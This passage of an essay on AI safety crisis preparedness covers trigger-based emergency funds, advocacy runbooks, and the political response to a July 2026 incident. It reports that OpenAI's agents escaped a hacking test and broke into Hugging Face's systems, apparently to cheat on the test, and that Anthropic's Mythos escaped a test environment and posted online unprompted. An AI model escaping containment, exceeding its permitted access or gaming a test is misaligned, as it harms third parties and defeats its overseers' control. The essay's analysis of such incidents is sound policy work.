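The economist Ashley Pople and three colleagues then compared households that had received the money with similar households that hadn't. Recipients were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were still eating better, had lost fewer assets, and had borrowed on less costly terms. The money wasn't assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see. The study also compared cash before a flood with no cash at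 all, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from sending the money early.

| Arrangement | What released the money | Speed | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic insurance window | Counted cases and deaths, in more than one country | 11 weeks from the declared emergency to the ruling, then five and a half months to transfer everything | Investors lose capital |
| Pandemic cash window | The steering body's judgment | Three days from approval, for one $10 million payment | Less money for the next outbreak |
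| Flood cash in Bangladesh | A forecast of high water | Before the flood peaked | Poor households receive cash they didn't need for a flood |

The insurance conditions had to be strict because investors bore the risk and would have demanded much more interest on bonds that could pay out on a forecast or a committee's opinion. A safety funder that holds its own money has no such investors, so it can act on a forecast instead of waiting for the equivalent of a death count, if it can tolerate false alarms. In Bangladesh, a false alarm would have wasted fairly little money, because $53 helps a poor family even in a dry month. If a safety reserve is released on a false alarm, research and policy grants still do some good, but computing time bought at crisis prices may do very little.

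### Why floods are easier to plan for

The Jamuna floods almost every year, and hydrologists have decades of measurements. Thirty years of records should include about six floods of a size that occurs once in five years on average. Hydrologists can run a forecasting model over those years and count how many of these floods it would have predicted and how many false alarms it would have raised. An aid agency can then choose a threshold with a false alarm rate it can accept, and adjust the threshold after the next flood.

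Nobody can use past cases to set a trigger for an intelligence explosion, because there has never been one. A funder can accept a 20% chance of being right when it releases the money, but it can't look up which reading on which measure corresponds to 20%. It also gets fewer chances to learn than a flood fund, which can collect new donations before the next monsoon if it pays out by mistake. A funder that empties its reserve on a false alarm may have nothing left for a real intelligence explosion.

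Forecasts about smaller events could give a funder some help in deciding whether crunch time has begun. Cotra is enthusiastic about a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which AI experts, economists and skilled forecasters predict things like benchmark scores and hiring over the coming months and years. The funder could then give more weight to the views of panelists whose predictions came true. But someone who is good at predicting next year's benchmark scores may still be wrong about what happens once AI automates research.

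A funder that can't calibrate its trigger shouldn't make the whole reserve depend on it. It could let a committee release up to a tenth at any time, as the steering body did for Ebola, and use the first payment to learn how quickly it can move money. The next part could depend on a forecast and the largest part on stronger evidence. The plan should set a date by which the funder will spend whatever is left. Without one, a condition as badly chosen as the rule about a second country could prevent the money from being released throughout the emergency it was meant for.

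## Written plans for advocacy in a crisis

A group that campaigns for laws has little control over when lawmakers will listen. They may ignore proposals for years, want one within days of a disaster, and lose interest a few months later. A reserve of money won't help much right after a disaster if nobody has written the bill or knows whom to call.

Dave Kasten, who works at the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, wrote a memo for an event in early 2026 about preparing for a moment when AI suddenly becomes the most important issue in the world, as the pandemic was about to in February 2020. He published it later that year. He had asked people who expected extreme changes from AI within two or three years what they would do at such a moment, and they had no specific answer beyond flying to Washington and talking to everyone they knew. Kasten admits that he hadn't finished a plan for his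 own job either.

Kasten wants every AI organization to keep a runbook for the one to three crises it thinks most likely to make AI the top issue in American life. He also wants staff to revise it twice a year and be able to start on as many tasks as possible at once. He expects most organizations to guess the wrong crises, but he thinks an imperfect plan is better than none.

The runbook should also change what an organization does before a crisis. Once staff have written it, they ask what they will wish they had already done. If the first task is to brief congressional committee staff whom nobody has met, someone should arrange to meet them now. If the organization plans to hand over a draft bill, someone has to write it in advance. This exercise is useful even if the guess about the crisis is wrong, because the same committee staff may handle a different one.

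### What past crises show

Kasten argues that people who handled past crises well used what they had already learned. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government turned earlier reports on intelligence and law enforcement into legislation. In the 2008 financial crisis, Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, used his academic work on financial panics and the Great Depression, while Henry Paulson and Timothy Geithner drew on their experience of markets and policy. In 2020, Anthony Fauci relied on the expertise and contacts he had gained over three decades of fighting epidemics.

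These cases support preparation, but not runbooks in particular. Bernanke and Fauci used their judgment to apply deep knowledge, and their offices let them act on it. A nonprofit has to persuade someone like them. The reports whose proposals became law after 2001 are closer to what an advocacy group could produce. A commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman proposed a homeland security agency in early 2001, and Congress created a similar department in November 2002.

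The same crisis shows how preparation can go wrong. Some American officials had wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government before September 2001, and the attacks gave them an opportunity, although Iraq hadn't carried them out. Kasten counts this as a bad use of old ideas. The plan had little to do with the event, so revising a runbook twice a year wouldn't prevent such a mistake. A better safeguard would be to write beside each task what must be true for it to make sense. For example, a group might push for stricter testing rules only if better tests could have caught the fault.

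Kasten also says there is no time to think once policymakers are in crisis mode. That is truer of the first response to a crisis than of later ones. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the 2001 attacks, but took more than a year to create the Department of Homeland Security. The New Deal began more than three years after the crash of 1929. An organization that misses the first weeks may still have time to influence the larger reforms.

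### The response to the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on the test. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

Kasten says some people told him that planning inspired by his memo had been very helpful in responding to this smaller crisis. He doesn't name them or say what they did differently. The public record shows who acted and when, but not which of them had a runbook.

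| Date | Days after disclosure | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | 2 | Members of the House | Proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" and a bill on security audits |
| 24 July | 3 | AI and technology companies | Urged the government not to ban open-weight models |
| 27 July | 6 | Dozens of AI companies, led by Nvidia | Formed an alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence |
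| 28 July | 7 | Employees of leading AI companies | Published a letter on the risks of fully automated AI research |
| 30 July | 9 | AI safety and policy groups | Asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation |
| 31 July | 10 | Public interest groups and academics | Asked Congress for an investigation |
| 3 August | 13 | Leaders of a House subcommittee, and 15 state attorneys general | Asked OpenAI for a briefing, and told it to preserve its data |

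Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes one bill that would let federal authorities halt AI models and another that would require accredited auditors to check the most powerful ones. The lawmakers probably had material ready, since few congressional offices could draft either bill in two days.

The companies responded nearly as fast, arguing against a ban on open-weight models while the news was still fresh. Anyone can download and run these models, and people can sometimes remove their protections. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that many people feared worse attacks once open models caught up with OpenAI's closed ones, which might take three to six months. Someone who commented on Kasten's memo had expected a wave of AI hacking to produce loud calls for such a ban,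 and worried that this would crowd out concern about AI systems pursuing their own goals.

The safety groups asked for less. MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident* reports that their letter of 30 July called on the administration to find out, with independent auditors, how the break-in happened and whether existing safeguards were adequate. The letter also asked it to use the findings to set up a rules-based process for assessing the risks of advanced AI. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* lists Kasten and Nate Soares among the signatories. The halt that Soares's organization, MIRI, campaigns for is a far larger demand, and some of the 14 signatories would probably not have supported it.

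Nine days isn't obviously slow for such a letter. Asking for an investigation is sensible while the facts are unclear, and METR didn't publish its detailed account of the agents' behaviour until weeks later. But the request left it to others to propose specific laws.

The next day's letter, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), called the incident a "historic inflection point" and blamed the lack of binding federal standards. The Alliance for Secure AI, which had helped lead the first letter, also signed this one. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* expressed doubt that a Republican Congress would investigate on the advice of liberal-leaning groups, but said the letter might show what Democrats would pursue if they won a chamber in November.

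It is hard to tell whether either letter made a difference. The 15 attorneys general, all Republicans, wrote to OpenAI three days after the second letter, but they cited new reporting about earlier warning signs inside the company. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, and Sam Altman declined to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). A day earlier, a legal advocacy group had sued OpenAI, seeking an order to keep its agents out of other people's computers. Ten weeks after the disclosure, the issue still had political attention that a slower group could use.

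Organizations could test runbooks more directly by publishing a short review after each crisis. They could report when staff first spoke to a lawmaker's office, which tasks staff had prepared, and which of those proved useless. Groups without a runbook could publish the same facts for comparison.

A runbook could also settle disputes that are hard to resolve under pressure. In an online discussion of METR's findings, one commenter wanted safety advocates to lobby Congress to subpoena METR, which would override its confidentiality agreement with OpenAI. Another thought this would be a highly dishonest way to treat OpenAI, and a third asked why Congress shouldn't subpoena OpenAI instead. An organization can decide before a crisis whether it would ever ask for such a subpoena, and can ask METR what it thinks.

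### Deciding when to start

Kasten's runbook has no trigger, so its users have to judge when to start. This suits advocacy because a campaign depends on whether politicians are paying attention, and the seriousness of an incident is a poor predictor of their attention.

The August 2026 essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes several earlier incidents that drew little political response. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model Claude to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several attacks. That winter, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April, Anthropic disclosed deep inside a 244-page document that its model Mythos had escaped a test environment and posted on public websites without instructions to do so.

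A written trigger such as "a model escapes its test environment and reaches the internet" would have fired in April, three months before most politicians took notice. The essay suggests that they noticed the July incident partly because OpenAI and Anthropic stressed its importance. If presentation matters that much, a well-prepared group might have made April the turning point by explaining the Mythos escape in plain language. The attempt might also have failed, since the July attack was more serious. The essay acknowledges in a footnote that OpenAI's models had found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw.

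Kasten warns that an organization that declares a crisis too early can "poison the well" for everyone else. People know this, so he expects social pressure to make them open their runbooks too late, and he tells them not to worry much about being early.

Directors feel pressure to wait because one who starts a campaign over nothing stands out, while one who waits too long has usually made the same mistake as many others. A director who expects four times as much blame for a false start as for waiting too long will hold off until she is 80% sure the opening is real, even if 50% would be enough because the two mistakes would do the field equal harm.

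If Kasten is right that people tend to act late, that is a reason to add a trigger to his runbook, which has none. A modest trigger could require only a meeting and leave the campaign to judgment, and a few unnecessary meetings wouldn't harm anyone else's reputation. For example, if a developer disclosed that its model had broken into an outside system, the organization's leaders would meet within 24 hours, decide whether to start the runbook, and write down why. They could approve smaller tasks that day, such as calling committee staff and publishing a plain explanation, and wait for more evidence before starting a national campaign.

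Informed readers who commented on Kasten's memo disagreed widely about timing. One asked whether now was the time to push for policies, and another wrote that it was, because OpenAI had stopped training. A third replied that advocates could do more than most people thought, but that this was not a real opening. He compared a real opening to a fire hose, and gave as examples the crash of 1929, the invasion of Poland, Pearl Harbor and perhaps Sputnik. At a minimum, he wanted the country to treat AI as a threat on the scale of the Soviet Union and be willing to mobilize accordingly. He wasn't sure he had seen such an opening in the United States in his lifetime.

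An organization with his standard might not use its runbook for decades, while one that shared the other reader's view would have used it in September. The two could agree on every fact about the training pause and still disagree about whether to use the runbook, because they have different ideas of what it is for. An organization should therefore write down how large an opportunity each set of tasks is meant for, since a request for a Senate hearing needs much less public alarm than a treaty does.

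### Which crisis to plan for

Marie Davidsen Buhl of Rethink Priorities, a research organization, had earlier proposed a group that would study scenarios for the whole AI safety field. The group would work out the best response to each scenario, find out how organizations would actually respond, and look for gaps that recur across scenarios. It would also run simulations to see how leaders cope under pressure. Her scenarios include a warning that transforms what is politically possible, strong evidence that human-level AI is a year away, and a war between the United States and China. In another scenario, the American government becomes unable to regulate AI, which would call for a very different plan.

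Buhl considered having the group write crisis playbooks, but preferred scenario analysis. She thought it was too hard to predict crises and the right responses, and too hard to get the important people to use the plans. She was also doubtful about keeping a reserve of people or money, and about monitoring for crises, because the signs are difficult to specify. There was a search in 2022 for someone to found a project to recruit emergency "reservists", but the project never started. Buhl based her views on about 20 hours of research and remained enthusiastic about several of the alternatives.

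Kasten's approach avoids one of Buhl's objections, because an organization that writes its own runbook doesn't have to persuade outsiders to use it. But if 20 organizations write runbooks separately, they may all plan to call the same few congressional offices on the same morning. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, humanitarian agencies responded to a similar problem by assigning a lead agency to each area, such as shelter or health. Safety groups could divide up committees and journalists in the same way, though Buhl thought it would be very difficult to get people to sign up to shared crisis plans.

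Chatham House, a British think tank on international affairs, gives similar advice to governments, international institutions and companies. Its researchers find that policymakers in a crisis usually turn to mechanisms that already exist, so they recommend drafting agreements in advance. An American-led proposal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, was ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The example shows that a draft can be kept ready until it has political support, but it offers little evidence of how quickly countries would act in an emergency, because no sudden disaster led to the agreement.

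Chatham House recommends fixing a draft's core obligations and keeping the other parts modular, so that negotiators can choose the ones that fit the crisis. This would also help a nonprofit that had prepared for a different crisis from the one that happened. Its draft bill could have separate sections on security testing, incident reporting and emergency shutdown, and it could promote the ones relevant to the incident.

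Chatham House also wants governments to have emergency powers that take effect automatically under predefined conditions, with judicial limits and public scrutiny. Written triggers are more important here than in a nonprofit's runbook, because a government that can shut down a company's systems whenever it sees fit could easily abuse that power. The worst an advocacy group can do by picking the wrong moment is run a bad campaign.

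The crisis might also be financial. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a forum post from around spring 2025, argues that a crash would be the best time to restrict AI companies, because they would be short of money and distracted, and journalists and the public would turn against them. But it also argues that safety groups would be badly placed to benefit, because warnings about powerful AI would sound absurd just after the industry had failed to deliver it. The post recommends building a broad movement outside the AI safety community, including people angry about AI for other reasons.

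Commenters doubted that a crash would help much, because computing power would become cheap for surviving companies, larger firms would buy the failed ones, and Google could keep funding research with income from its other businesses. The post's figures are also out of date. It cited OpenAI's $300 billion valuation as a sign that investment couldn't grow much further, but investment has kept growing. A crash is still possible, and it could be larger after a larger boom.

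A crash would require almost the opposite of the July response, with different allies and less talk of what AI can do. Organizations may also disagree about what a crash means. The commenter who wanted 80,000 Hours to commit to a plan saw a fall in AI investment as a reason to return to other causes, while the forum post presents it as the moment to campaign hardest.

Some turning points have a date, which makes planning easier. A grantmaker for meat alternatives who took up Kasten's idea pointed out that Donald Trump had roughly an even chance of winning the 2024 election. Even so, most global health and climate funders were unprepared when his government dismantled the US aid agency and cut much of the country's climate spending. A funder could have written a full if-then plan for each result, because nobody needs to judge whether an election has happened.

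### The case against waiting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object to any strategy that depends on a future alarm. In *Will there be warning shots?*, written in August 2025 for the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they said the world had already paid little attention when AI systems lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests. They doubt that a clear warning will ever come. They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet, and that one that could kill everyone wouldn't make a clumsy attempt first.

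They also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from the accidents that do happen. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers might say they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against the next one. COVID-19 should have been an ideal occasion to restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous, whether or not such research caused the pandemic, but the research continued largely unhindered.

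The response to the Hugging Face break-in fits this prediction only partly. Two bills in two days show more than indifference. But Nvidia and its partners responded to an attack by AI with a plan for more AI tools, and *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that industry critics blame many of this year's incidents on poor security at the companies. People who see only a security failure will ask for better security, which might do little about a system that deliberately works around its restrictions. Advocates who want a broader response have to explain that danger before the next incident, because few people will learn about it from the news coverage.

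Yudkowsky and Soares use Iraq differently from Kasten. For them it shows that prepared politicians can use a shock to carry out a policy they already wanted, and they hope that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way. The disaster would be more closely connected to the ban than the September 11 attacks were to Iraq, since both concern AI. But voters might trust advocates less the next time if they later decided that the advocates had exploited an unrelated accident.

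None of this is an argument against runbooks. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves want people in governments to be ready for a warning, and Kasten never tells organizations to stay quiet until one comes. When a reader of his memo suggested campaigning immediately, the reply was that it was a good time for advocacy, but at least one bigger shock was probably still to come, so organizations should both campaign now and prepare for it.

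Doing both may take little staff time. Buhl estimated that a pilot study of one scenario would take two people one month and cost about $16,000 in salaries. At that rate, a ten-person organization could prepare for three crises with about 5% of its staff time in the first year, not counting revisions. Some of that work would also help the current campaign, since a bill drafted for a crisis can go to a sympathetic legislator now.
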